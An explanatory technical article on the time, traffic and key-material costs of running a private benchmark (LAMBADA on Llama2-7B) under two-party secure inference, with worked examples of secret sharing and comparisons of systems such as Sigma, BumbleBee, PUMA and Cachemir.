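# What it costs to run a benchmark on a billion-parameter model when neither side may see the other's data

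## The audit, the two parties and the units of cost

Two-party secure inference is a set of cryptographic methods for running a neural network when one party holds the network, another holds the input, and neither will show its data to the other. The parties exchange random-looking messages and compute on what they receive, which eventually produces the network's output. Cryptographers worked out in the 1980s that any computation can run this way, but it took much longer to run large networks. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) traces a line of systems that grew from handling thousands of parameters (also called weights, the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) to hundreds of millions, and presents a system that handles billions. A protected run is still far slower than an ordinary one, and for models of that size the parties exchange gigabytes of data for each question.

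These methods can be used to test a model. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. If both the questions and the weights are secret, one side has to reveal its data before the test can start, unless the two run it under encryption. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) call this private benchmarking in *TRUCE*.

In one such audit, the auditor holds 5,153 items, each a question with its expected answer. The items are the test passages of LAMBADA, a benchmark that Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues built from unpublished novels and described in *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016). A passage is about 75 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the task is to supply its last word. Human readers could guess that word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. One passage describes a breakfast of toast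 and fruit under a tree and breaks off at "It almost made up for the lack of"; the missing word is "coffee". The company holds the weights of Llama2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Anyone can download both the passages and the weights, so the secrecy here is only assumed. The pairing is useful because Gupta and colleagues and Rajore and colleagues both report figures for it.

Both sides know the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of operations and the sizes of the matrices, because secure inference of this kind does not hide it. Let M be the architecture, w the weights, xᵢ the i-th question and lᵢ its expected answer. Each item yields a match bit zᵢ, which is 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ and 0 otherwise. The result of the audit is the accuracy, (z₁ + … + z₅₁₅₃) / 5,153, which is how Rajore and colleagues define the output. Many inference protocols instead give the auditor the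 model's predictions to mark, so the auditor learns all 5,153 predictions as well as the score. Gupta and colleagues set aside the separate problem of what an auditor could infer about the weights from those predictions.

*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) describes the dilemma: either the client uploads its private data or the owner sends out its private model. A company that sends out its weights gives away its product. An auditor who uploads the test items risks finding them in the next model's training data, and the score would then no longer measure ability. A survey that Rajore and colleagues cite estimated that researchers had leaked 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to closed models by querying them.

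The case for encryption depends on how much the test items are worth. Paperno and colleagues paid an average of $1.24 for each passage that survived their filters, so the 5,153 test items cost about $6,400. An auditor could use a set that cheap once, without encryption, and then buy another. Encryption is easier to justify when the items take experts' time to write, or when the auditor wants to reuse them with several companies and on next year's models. The two sides could also have a trusted third party run the test, or run it on confidential hardware, a processor that keeps its data hidden from the machine's operator. Both options replace the cryptography with trust in somebody else.

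### What happens in a forward pass

A forward pass runs the model once over its input to predict the next token. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama2-7B), so an input of 128 tokens becomes a table with 128 rows and 4,096 columns. The table then goes through 32 blocks with the same layout.

Each block has two main parts. The first, attention, multiplies the table by three weight matrices to get three new tables, usually called Q, K and V. Multiplying Q by K, with K's rows and columns swapped, gives a score for every pair of tokens. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to 1, which determine how much each row of V contributes to the result. Llama2-7B does this in 32 parallel "heads" in every block. The second part, the feed-forward network, uses a matrix multiplication to widen each row to 11,008 numbers, applies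 an activation function to each number, and multiplies the row back down to 4,096. Before each part, a normalization step rescales each row to a standard size. After the last block, one more multiplication gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction.

The matrix multiplications are linear: they consist of nothing but products and sums. The other steps are not, and there are a great many of them. Gupta and colleagues give the counts for an input of 128 tokens:

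| Non-linear step | Formula | Number per pass | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (SiLU) | x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 45,088,768 | 128 tokens × 11,008 numbers × 32 blocks |
| Softmax | e^(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − m), where m is the largest score | 131,072 | 128 tokens × 32 heads × 32 blocks |
| Normalization | γ · xᵢ / √(Σⱼ xⱼ² / k), for a row of k numbers | 8,192 | 128 tokens × 2 per block × 32 blocks |

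The linear part needs roughly one multiplication per weight per token, or about 900 billion for the same input. With some 20,000 multiplications for every SiLU, the activation function adds very little to the work of ordinary inference. In secure inference, however, Gupta and colleagues say that the non-linear steps dominate the running time. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, still name these steps, along with the rescaling of numbers, as the main remaining overhead in systems that run on graphics processors.

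A LAMBADA item takes one forward pass, because the answer is the next word. (A rare word may take more than one token, but the example audit counts one pass per item.) For a longer answer, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one forward pass, which produces the first token of the answer. Each further token takes another forward pass, called a decoding step. An answer of 200 tokens therefore needs one pass over the prompt and 199 decoding steps. These steps must run one after another because each takes the previous step's token as input.

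### Arithmetic on shares

Secret sharing splits a number into two random-looking parts, one for each party, that reveal it only when combined. Real systems work with whole numbers modulo a power of two, but modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits, is easier to follow.

Suppose one number in the auditor's question is x = 7 and one weight in the company's model is w = 5. The auditor picks 62 at random, keeps it, and sends the company 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The company likewise splits 5 into 31 for the auditor and 74 for itself. The company learns nothing about x from 45, because for every possible x there is a number the auditor could have kept that, added to 45, gives x modulo 100.

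Addition requires no messages between the parties. The auditor adds its two shares (62 + 31 = 93), and the company adds its own (45 + 74 = 119, or 19 after keeping only the last two digits). Combining the results gives 93 + 19 = 112, or 12, which is the correct sum. Multiplying by a number that both parties know also requires no messages.

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. The product is (62 + 45) × (31 + 74). The auditor can compute 62 × 31 and the company can compute 45 × 74, but the mixed terms 62 × 74 and 45 × 31 each need one number from each party. The parties usually solve this with a multiplication triple, also called a Beaver triple after its inventor. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The parties hold shares of all three before they start, and neither party knows their values. Let a = 13 and b = 9, so that c = 117, which is 17 modulo 100.

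| Number | Value | Auditor's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| w | 5 | 31 | 74 |
| a | 13 | 81 | 32 |
| b | 9 | 55 | 54 |
| c = a × b | 17 | 71 | 46 |
| x × w | 35 | 57 | 78 |

The last row follows the method in *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025). The parties exchange their shares of a + x and b + w to learn the sums ε = 20 and δ = 14, which reveal nothing about x or w because a and b are random masks. Each party then computes ε × (its share of w) − δ × (its share of a) + (its share of c). The auditor gets 20 × 31 − 14 × 81 + 71 = −443, or 57 modulo 100. The company gets 20 × 74 − 14 × 32 + 46 = 1,078, or 78 modulo 100. These add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100, which matches 7 × 5. The method works for any numbers because (a + x)w − (b + w)a + ab = xw. Secure inference handles the linear layers in the same way, with matrices in place of single numbers.

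A triple can be used only once. If the auditor masked a second number, 10, with the same a = 13, the company would see 23 after having seen 20, and would know that the two secrets differ by 3. Ma and colleagues likewise require fresh masks for every number in every run of their system. Secure inference therefore uses large amounts of single-use random data, called key material. This material does not depend on the question, so the parties can obtain it in a preparation phase and keep the online phase, when the item and the model are used, comparatively short. They can make the material themselves with the tools described below, or get it from a dealer, a helper that both trust not to collude with the other side.

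Comparisons are difficult to do with shares. Suppose the parties need to know whether x is below 50. The auditor's share of 7 is 62, but its share of 57 would also be 62 if the company held 95 instead of 45. The answer depends on how the two shares carry when added, which neither party can see alone. One standard method converts the shares into shares of the separate binary digits and works out the carry from those. This requires many small multiplications, some of which have to wait for others. Comparisons are common in the model's computation. Softmax has to find the largest score in a row. For SiLU, *BumbleBee*, by Lu, Huang and colleagues, uses a different simple formula on each of four intervals, with boundaries at −8, −4 and 4, so the parties must find out under encryption which interval a number falls into.

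Linear layers can require comparisons too. Weights are fractions, which the systems store as whole numbers by multiplying them by 2¹² = 4,096 and rounding. The product of two such numbers carries the factor twice, so every matrix multiplication ends with a division by 4,096, and doing that division exactly on shares takes a comparison. The rounding has little effect on the score. Gupta and colleagues report 69.92% on the 5,153 items with their arithmetic and 70.17% with ordinary arithmetic, a net difference of 13 items.

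### Three more tools

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data while it stays encrypted, so the two parties can use it to compute the mixed terms that caused the trouble above. The auditor encrypts its 62 and sends it to the company. The company multiplies the encrypted number by 74, subtracts a random number, say 20, and sends the result back. The auditor decrypts it, gets 4,568, and keeps the last two digits, 68. Now 68 and 20 are shares of 62 × 74, and neither party has learned the other's factor. Fully homomorphic systems run the whole network on encrypted input, which requires almost no messages between start and finish but much more computation.

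In oblivious transfer, a receiver obtains one of several messages without the sender learning which. This lets the two parties multiply the receiver's secret bit by the sender's secret number. Suppose the sender's number is 74. The sender picks a random number, say 20, and offers two messages, 20 and 94. The receiver takes the first if its bit is 0 and the second if its bit is 1. The sender keeps −20 as its own share, so the two shares add up to 0 or 74. If the receiver has a longer number instead of a single bit, the parties need one transfer for each binary digit. Lu and colleagues write that, for matrix multiplication, oblivious transfer needs less computing than homomorphic encryption but sends far more data.

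Function secret sharing splits a function, where the other methods split a number. A dealer turns the function into two keys, each party evaluates its key alone, and the results add up to the function's value. For example, suppose the parties want to test whether a secret x, here 7, is below 50. The dealer picks a random mask, say 30, and makes keys for the function "is this number, less 30, below 50?". The parties open only the masked value, 7 + 30 = 37. At the point 37, one party's key gives 58 and the other's gives 43, which add up to 101, or 1 modulo 100, meaning yes. Neither key reveals the mask. The comparison takes very little communication between the parties, but the dealer has to make and send a new pair of keys for each comparison, and the parties have to store them.

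### Four quantities to count

The cost of an audit has four components. Computing time is how long the processors work. Traffic is the total data sent between the machines, in gigabytes. A round is one exchange of messages for which both parties must wait. Key material, finally, is whatever the preparation phase has to produce and the parties have to store until they use it up. For the online phase, the time on the clock is roughly

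computing time + traffic ÷ bandwidth + rounds × network delay,

though a good implementation overlaps some of these.

Rounds are the least intuitive of the four units. To find the largest of 128 scores, the parties compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for seven levels. Each level takes two rounds in the protocol of Gupta and colleagues, for a total of 14. Every softmax in a block can share the same 14 rounds, but the 32 blocks run one after another, so finding the maximum takes 448 rounds per forward pass. If each round has a delay of 0.02 milliseconds, as between machines in one building, the total wait is about a hundredth of a second. At 70 milliseconds, a typical figure for a long-distance link, it is half a minute. A decoding step does about a 128th of this pass's activation work but still goes through all 32 blocks in order, so it needs almost as many rounds.

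A system can do well on one measure and badly on another, and papers tend to lead with the measure on which their own system does well. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared several approaches on BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, using measured computation and modelled networks. On a local network, a system using function secret sharing took 2.3 seconds per input in the online phase, and one that converts shares into binary digits took 8.2 seconds. Including the preparation phase reversed the ranking, with the first taking 24 seconds and the second 9.1. Fully homomorphic encryption took an estimated 149 seconds on every network they tried, which is much slower than both on a local network but faster than both on a slow long-distance link when preparation is included.

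A protocol can also do well on one of the other measures and badly on another. De Viti and colleagues found that garbled circuits, an older technique that encrypts a computation as a network of logic gates, compared numbers with the lowest delay among the protocols in its class but sent a huge amount of data, because each binary digit becomes a 128-bit string. For one SiLU on ordinary processors, the protocol of Gupta and colleagues sends 58 bytes online but uses about 1.46 kilobytes of key material, so counting only online traffic misses most of the data. Huang and colleagues found that at cloud prices, the cost of interactive protocols depends mainly on the volume of traffic, including preparation, so a fast protocol isn't necessarily a cheap one. They also found that when stored keys ran out, a small image classifier on a slow link fell from about 6 queries a second to 0.4.

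Most published figures assume semi-honest security, which protects against a party that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. Gupta, Lu and Ma and their colleagues all assume it, and Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) also class BOLT, SHAFT and Ditto, three other systems for language models, as semi-honest. This is a weakness for an audit, because the company has a stake in the score and so a reason to cheat. Malicious security also covers a party that departs from the protocol, but it adds overhead. Systems that rely on a dealer further assume that this helper exists and does not collude with either side. Ma and colleagues call their dealer "conceptual", but an actual audit would have to name one.

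## One forward pass between two parties alone

Papers on secure inference often report "minutes per token", which can refer to two different times. Time to first token is how long the forward pass takes to read the whole prompt and produce one token. Time per token, in the strict sense, is how long a decoding step takes. Running a LAMBADA item takes only the time to first token.

Lu and colleagues report a time to first token for BumbleBee, a system that needs no dealer. They ran LLaMA-7B, Meta's predecessor to Llama2-7B with the same dimensions, on a prompt of 8 tokens. Generating one token took 7.96 minutes and 6.27 GB of traffic. Each party had a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, connected by a 1 gigabit-per-second link with a round trip of half a millisecond. Lu and colleagues do not time a preparation phase separately, so the 7.96 minutes include everything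 except loading the weights from disk.

Eight tokens is only about the length of "It almost made up for the lack of", without the rest of the passage that lets a reader guess that the next word is "coffee".

### Multiplying encrypted matrices

In BumbleBee, the company keeps its weights as ordinary numbers, and the parties split only the table of numbers passing through the network into shares. Call the auditor's share A, the company's share C and a weight matrix W. The parties need to compute AW + CW. The company can compute CW by itself. AW is a mixed term, so the auditor encrypts A and the company multiplies it by W under homomorphic encryption, as with 62 × 74 earlier. Attention also multiplies pairs of shared tables, such as Q and K. Each of these products has two mixed terms, so the parties go through the procedure twice.

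Encrypting each number separately would be far too slow. The encryption scheme works on polynomials with 8,192 coefficients, and multiplying two polynomials performs many small multiplications and additions in one go. Suppose the parties want the product of the row (1, 2) and the column (9, 11), which is 1 × 9 + 2 × 11 = 31. They write the row backwards as 2 + X and the column as 9 + 11X. Then

(2 + X)(9 + 11X) = 18 + 31X + 11X²,

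and the middle coefficient is the answer.

The 18 and the 11 are unneeded by-products, as are most coefficients when the matrices are large. Earlier protocols sent these coefficients back anyway, because the auditor has to decrypt a whole polynomial to read any part of it. Multiplying a 16 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 3,072 matrix, a typical size for a small language model, required about 25 MB of ciphertext.

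In Lu and colleagues' method, the company removes the by-products before sending anything back. It can flip the sign of every coefficient in an odd position of an encrypted polynomial. When it adds the result to the original, those coefficients cancel and the others double, and a division at the start offsets the doubling. Repeating this at wider and wider spacings leaves a useful coefficient in, for example, every 64th position and zeros elsewhere. The company then shifts 64 such polynomials by different numbers of places and adds them, producing one full ciphertext instead of 64 nearly empty ones.

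The table shows what this achieves for multiplying a 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix on the same 1-gigabit link.

| Method | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer | 18.41 GB | 160 s |
| Homomorphic encryption, no compression | 30.16 MB | 0.66 s |
| Homomorphic encryption, older compression | 5.02 MB | 7.07 s |
| Homomorphic encryption, BumbleBee's compression | 5.02 MB | 0.51 s |

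### Polynomials and oblivious transfer for the rest

Polynomials also replace the activation function, though here they are ordinary formulas in x and not a way of packing numbers. Below −8, SiLU is so close to 0 that BumbleBee uses a tiny constant, and above 4 it is so close to x that BumbleBee uses x itself, less the same constant. A quadratic covers the stretch from −8 to −4. Between −4 and 4 the formula is approximately

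0.0085 + 0.5x + 0.2281x² − 0.0111x⁴ + 0.00027x⁶.

At x = 2 this gives 1.761, and the true value is 1.762.

The parties evaluate both polynomials for every number, because evaluating only the right one would reveal which interval the number is in. They compute the powers of x with homomorphic encryption. Squaring a shared number takes half as much work as multiplying two different ones, which is one reason the formula has mostly even powers. The parties then compare x with −8, −4 and 4 to produce shared bits that keep the right result and multiply the others by zero.

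The comparisons use oblivious transfer and process the binary digits of the shares in groups of four. For each group, the sender prepares an answer for each of the 16 values the receiver's digits could have, and the receiver retrieves one. All three comparisons involve the same number, so the sender can pack three answers into each message, and the parties need one set of transfers instead of three. For GeLU, a function similar to SiLU, this cut the computing time by 35%. Lu and colleagues also ignore the lowest digits in the comparison. A number very close to a boundary may then get the wrong polynomial, but the two polynomials have nearly equal values there.

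Softmax requires exponentials. The parties first subtract the largest score in each row, so no score is above zero. BumbleBee then replaces eˣ with (1 + x/64)⁶⁴, which takes one division by 64 and six squarings. If x is below −14, it sets the exponential to zero.

These approximations could change a benchmark score. On 1,000 examples of a question-answering test, BERT-Base scored 90.2% under BumbleBee and 90.3% without encryption, a difference of one example. Lu and colleagues did not run such a test with LLaMA-7B, so an auditor would want to try the approximations on an open model of that size before relying on the score.

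### Where the eight minutes go

Lu and colleagues also break the LLaMA-7B run down by operation. The table below groups the smaller ones.

| Operation | Number of runs | Time (s) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by weight matrices | 225 | 316.3 | 1,229 |
| SiLU | 32 | 17.3 | 2,182 |
| Products of single shared numbers | 612 | 16.6 | 1,924 |
| Products of two shared matrices (attention) | 64 | 11.8 | 803 |
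| Turning tokens into rows of numbers | 16 | 10.8 | 80 |
| Exponentials, reciprocals, comparisons and the like | 403 | 12.4 | 201 |

The listed operations account for all of the reported 6.27 GB of traffic but only 385 of the 478 seconds.

The 225 weight multiplications, seven in each of the 32 blocks and one at the end, take 82% of the itemized time but only 19% of the traffic. SiLU and the products of single numbers account for 64% of the traffic and 9% of the time. The whole 6.27 GB would cross a 1-gigabit link in about 54 seconds, so a faster link could save at most a minute, and faster homomorphic encryption would help much more.

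Sigma's dealer accounts for the apparent contradiction with Gupta and colleagues' finding that non-linear steps dominate the running time. The dealer gives the parties random matrices that let them multiply at nearly ordinary speed. Two parties alone have to do the multiplication with homomorphic encryption.

Papers give BumbleBee's time for LLaMA-7B sometimes as 14 minutes and sometimes as 8, because the figures come from different versions of the BumbleBee paper. In the earlier version, Lu and colleagues reported 13.87 minutes for the same 8-token prompt and link speed, on machines with more processors (104 each). Almost all of the later gain came from faster multiplication by the weight matrices, which took 747 seconds in the earlier version and 316 in the published one. The other listed operations fell only from 80 seconds in total to 69, and traffic from 6.82 to 6.27 GB.

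Graphics processors are the obvious next step, since work cited by Lu and colleagues used them to speed up the sign-flipping operation by up to two orders of magnitude. But when Ma and colleagues tried to run BumbleBee's encrypted computation on a graphics processor, the program failed to compile. They used ordinary processors instead and needed 287 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model, with a 128-token prompt. Lu and colleagues had reported 184 seconds. The two teams may well have used different machines, but the gap suggests that an auditor might not match published times.

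### A longer prompt

Lu and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B at a single prompt length, so measurements of how time and traffic grow with length have to come from smaller models. With GPT-2, BumbleBee took 1.48 minutes and 2.77 GB for 64 tokens, and 3.06 minutes and 6.61 GB for 128. Doubling the prompt roughly doubled the time and multiplied the traffic by 2.4. Traffic grows faster than the prompt because attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. The exponentials in softmax account for 2% of the traffic in the 8-token LLaMA run and 21% in the 128-token GPT-2 run.

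If the time and traffic of the LLaMA-7B run grew in proportion to the number of tokens, a 75-token LAMBADA item would take 75 minutes and 59 GB of traffic. The traffic estimate is fairly reliable for SiLU, the largest entry in the table, because the number of SiLU evaluations is exactly proportional to the number of tokens. SiLU alone would account for 20 GB.

The time estimate is probably too high, because a short prompt uses homomorphic encryption inefficiently. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* reports timings for Vicuna-7B, a model derived from LLaMA, on machines with 64 virtual processors. The set-up used BumbleBee's protocols for the non-linear functions and a newer method, from a system called Nimbus, for the matrices. At 1 gigabit per second and a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds, one block took 7.11 seconds for 4 tokens and 8.67 seconds for 8, or about 0.4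 seconds for each extra token. If that rate held, 75 tokens would take about 35 seconds per block, or 19 minutes for all 32 blocks.

Both numbers are extrapolations to a prompt about nine times as long as the longest one they are based on. Without a dealer, one LAMBADA item probably takes between 20 and 75 minutes, not eight.

Distance between the machines can matter as much as prompt length. On a 400-megabit-per-second link with a one-way delay of 40 milliseconds, the same block took 22.49 seconds for 8 tokens, or 12 minutes for all 32 blocks instead of 4.6. The delay adds up because a single non-linear step can require more than a hundred rounds of communication.

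### A later token

The 8-token run overstates the work needed for a decoding step. When the model adds a token, the K and V rows of all earlier tokens stay the same, so the parties can keep their shares of those rows in a key-value cache and process only one new row instead of eight.

A pass over fewer tokens is not proportionally faster. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* compares passes over 1 and 16 tokens for three models, two software frameworks and four kinds of network, and the 16-token pass took only 1.07 to 1.77 times as long. The short pass is slow partly because the number of communication rounds hardly depends on the number of tokens. Also, each encrypted polynomial has room for 8,192 numbers, while a single token's row has 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-7B, so much of the encrypted arithmetic is done on empty slots.

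So a decoding step in BumbleBee takes somewhat less than 7.96 minutes. The traffic falls by a larger proportion than the time, since the SiLUs and most of the single-number products shrink to an eighth.

The same paper uses this observation in a faster method for generating text, called Post. The auditor runs a small public model on its own machine to predict the next few tokens. The parties then run the secret model on all the predictions in one secure pass, which takes only slightly longer than a pass over one token. They keep the predictions before the first rejected one, and the pass also produces one more token. Random choices in the procedure ensure that the text follows exactly the same probabilities as text from the secret model alone.

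When a public model of 160 million parameters, first trained to imitate Vicuna-7B, made the guesses, the secret model accepted 59% to 69% of them, depending on the task. By the paper's formula, each pass replaces about 2.5 to 3.2 ordinary decoding steps. A pass over eight guesses takes about 280 seconds on the faster of the two links, so each token takes roughly 85 to 115 seconds. Guessing tokens doesn't speed up a LAMBADA item, because all the computation goes into processing the prompt.

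### Why three parties are faster

PUMA, another system that can run LLaMA-7B, spreads the computation over three parties, so its apparently much lower figures are not directly comparable with BumbleBee's. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported 200 seconds and 1.794 GB for an 8-token prompt and one output token.

A three-party protocol splits each secret number into three parts and gives each party two of them. Multiplying two secret numbers means multiplying every part of one by every part of the other. At least one party holds both factors of each of these nine products, so the parties can multiply their own parts directly, and then each sends one masked number to a neighbour. They need no homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer. The drawback is that any two parties together hold all three parts of every secret number. In an audit, the third party could help the company recover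 the test items, or help the auditor recover the weights, and the protocol would not prevent it.

The hardware was different too. Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on three servers, each with 128 threads and a terabyte of memory, with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds between them. Lu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running PUMA's code on their own machines. For GPT-2 with 64 tokens at 1 gigabit per second, PUMA took 1.20 minutes and BumbleBee took 1.48. At 400 megabits per second, BumbleBee was faster, taking 2.05 minutes to PUMA's 2.42, because it sent 2.77 GB and PUMA sent 7.82 GB. Dong and colleagues had measured 25 seconds for the same task on a link of about 5 gigabits per second.

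PUMA's figures also show how loosely researchers use "per token". Generating a second token after the 8-token prompt added 164 seconds and 2.06 GB, more traffic than the first token required. With a key-value cache, that step would have processed one row and sent a fraction of the data. The extra traffic is close to what a fresh pass over nine tokens would need, so the parties seem to have reprocessed the whole sequence. The abstract of the journal version, by Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), still gives "less than 5 minutes to generate 1 token" without a prompt length.

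### Fully homomorphic encryption on a graphics processor

The fastest recent result for two parties without a dealer comes from *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), which reports less than 100 seconds per output token for Llama-3-8B, a later Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on a graphics processor. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, and the company's machine does nearly all the work, so a slow link has little effect and the auditor needs hardly any computing power.

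Every multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further computation. When none is left, the company has to refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation. Earlier systems of this type also had no good way to store a key-value cache under encryption, so they had to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

Yu and colleagues designed a layout for the encrypted cache that lets the company add a row with almost no computation. Empty places are a bigger problem here because a ciphertext has room for tens of thousands of numbers, so they fill it with interleaved copies of the token's row. One operation can then multiply the row by several parts of a weight matrix. They also chose better points at which to bootstrap, which halved the time spent bootstrapping for Llama-3-8B. On ordinary processors, Cachemir ran 49 times as fast as MOAI and 67 times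 as fast as THOR, two systems from 2025 that also use fully homomorphic encryption.

Cachemir's 100 seconds is a true time per token for a decoding step with a cache. It is the best available figure for long answers, about level with what Post achieves on ordinary processors, but it does not measure the time needed to read a question. If the company fed a 75-token LAMBADA passage through Cachemir one token at a time, the item could take up to two hours. For short answers to long questions, the better estimate is still the twenty to seventy-five minutes per item from BumbleBee and its successors.

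## One forward pass with key material prepared in advance

Two parties working alone need something like 20 to 75 minutes for a LAMBADA item, mostly because the company has to multiply encrypted matrices. A dealer can do much of that work before the auditor has chosen the item. Sigma, which Gupta and colleagues built on this idea, runs Llama2-7B on a 128-token input in 23 seconds. The 23 seconds cover only the online phase, and making the key material for that input and sending it to one party takes ten times as long.

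### Computing on masked numbers

In BumbleBee, each party holds one share of every number in the network. In Sigma, both parties instead see the same number, the true value x plus a random mask r that only the dealer knows. In the earlier example, x = 7 and r = 30 gave the masked value 37.

Take one step g of the network, such as an activation function. The dealer picks a mask for its input and another for its output, and makes a pair of keys for the function

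f(x̂) = g(x̂ − r_in) + r_out,

which takes off the input mask, applies g and puts on the output mask. Each party evaluates its own key on the masked value x̂ and gets a share of the result. Suppose g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and the output mask is 12. From the input 37, the parties get shares of 7 + 12 = 19, for example 64 and 55. They exchange these shares, both learn 19, and use it as the masked input to the next step.

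The dealer gives the auditor the masks for the question and the company the masks for the weights, so each can send its data to the other masked. Whoever is entitled to the result also gets the mask for the final number and subtracts it to recover the result. The dealer also supplies multiplication triples for the matrix multiplications.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose the parties need to know whether x is below 50 but can see only x̂ = x + r. Adding r moves the numbers from 0 to 49 to a stretch that begins at r and may run past 99 and continue from 0. Ma and colleagues use a rule that works in both cases. Let θ be r + 50 modulo 100, and let w be 1 if r + 50 reaches 100 and 0 if it does not. Then

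[x < 50] = [x̂ < θ] + [x̂ < r] + w, modulo 2,

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

| x | r | x̂ | θ | [x̂ < θ] | [x̂ < r] | w | Sum modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 37 | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (below 50) |
| 57 | 30 | 87 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 95 | 2 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (below 50) |
| 57 | 95 | 52 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The parties know x̂ but not r, θ or w. The dealer hides θ in one pair of keys and r in another, each for testing whether a number is below the hidden value, and splits w into two random bits. In the top row, the auditor's three bits might be 0, 1 and 1, and the company's 1, 1 and 1. Modulo 2, the auditor's bits add up to 0 and the company's to 1, so the total is 1, meaning yes. Neither party has to send anything after x̂ becomes known.

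Even w has to stay secret. If the parties learned that w is 1 in the third row, they would know that r is at least 50, and from x̂ = 2 they could work out that x is between 3 and 52. The size of a key can leak information in the same way if the program leaves out a comparison that is unnecessary for certain masks. Ma and colleagues therefore pad all keys for the same function to the same size. In a small test of one activation function, padding raised evaluation time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

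Sigma uses a related rule that needs only one pair of keys per comparison. Each key contains a random starting value and corrections for most of the input's binary digits. Each party works through the digits of the masked value, scrambling its starting value as it goes. The corrections make the two parties' final bits differ if the answer is yes and match if it is no.

Comparing n-bit numbers takes a key of 129(n − 8) + 255 bits, according to Gupta and colleagues' formula. Softmax in Llama2-7B compares 37-bit numbers, so each party uses up 3,996 bits of key, or about 500 bytes, to get its share of a one-bit result. Finding the largest scores in a 128-token pass takes about 8.3 million comparisons, which use about 4 GB of keys per party.

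Activation functions also use a table. Sigma computes SiLU(x) as ReLU(x) − δ(x), where δ is a small correction that is the same for x and −x and rounds to zero outside the range from −16 to 16. At x = 2, ReLU gives 2 and δ is 0.238, so the result is 1.762. The parties look up δ in a public table of 1,024 entries, using keys that hide which entry they read. They need three comparisons to find the sign of x and check whether x lies within the table's range. All three use the same masked number, shifted by known amounts, so one comparison key is enough.

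### Why a mask must never serve two values

As with multiplication triples, using the same mask for two values reveals their difference. In an audit, that could be enough to expose the test set.

Suppose the dealer issued the same masks for two LAMBADA items. The company would see the difference between the first row of numbers in one item and the first row in the other. It knows the row of 4,096 numbers that stands for each token, because these rows are part of its weights. Llama2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which makes about a billion possible pairs, and a computer can quickly find the pair that produces the observed difference. Position by position, the company could read most of both passages. (Where the two tokens are the same, it would learn only that.)

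The rule forbids using the same mask for a second value, but the same masked value can be used in several computations, as in the three comparisons for SiLU. This makes the masks for the weights a special case, because the weights stay the same from one item to the next.

*KORD* (2026), a design for faster key generation, describes the keys as "consumable objects" and points out that their source has to supply them as fast as the computation uses them. A Llama2-7B pass evaluates 45 million activation functions in 23 seconds, so it consumes about two million activation keys a second.

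### Sigma's online phase

Gupta and colleagues gave each party a machine with one A6000 graphics processor and a terabyte of main memory. The link between the machines carried 9.4 gigabits per second with a round trip of 0.05 milliseconds. All inputs were 128 tokens long.

| | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Online time | 23.09 s | 37.59 s |
| Online traffic, both directions | 12.07 GB | 18.90 GB |
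| Online time on a long-distance link | 5.72 min | 8.34 min |
| Key material | 255.41 GB | 419.01 GB |
| Time to generate it | 20.13 s | 40.57 s |
| Time to transfer it | 217.37 s | 356.61 s |

An ordinary run of the 7-billion-parameter model took 0.37 seconds, so the online phase takes about 60 times as long. The preparation and online phase together take about 700 times as long.

CrypTen, an earlier system, also uses a dealer and graphics processors but converts shares into binary digits for comparisons. On the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it took 108 seconds and 46.9 GB online, compared with 7.2 seconds and 4.0 GB for Sigma. It ran out of graphics memory on both Llama2 models. CrypTen also lets each party round its own share after a multiplication. This adds almost no overhead but is insecure, according to work that Gupta and colleagues cite. Sigma instead rounds with comparison keys.

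The non-linear steps are no longer the bottleneck in Gupta and colleagues' system at this size, although they describe these steps as the bottleneck of secure inference. SiLU takes 2.4 of the 23 seconds, softmax 1.3 and normalization 1.5. On ordinary processors the same steps took 86 seconds. Much of the remaining time is probably spent moving key material. In BERT-large, which has 330 million parameters, copying keys from main memory to the graphics processor took half the running time. For Llama2-7B, a graphics processor with 46 GB of memory must load 255 GB of keys during a single pass.

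The reported online traffic can't include the masked weights, which the company has to send to the auditor before the first pass. The 32 blocks contain 6.48 billion weights, and at the 48 bits per number that Sigma uses for this model, the masked weights come to about 39 GB. That is three times the reported traffic and would take another half minute on the fast link. The company could send them once for the whole audit if the masks stayed the same, but would have to send them again for every item if the masks changed.

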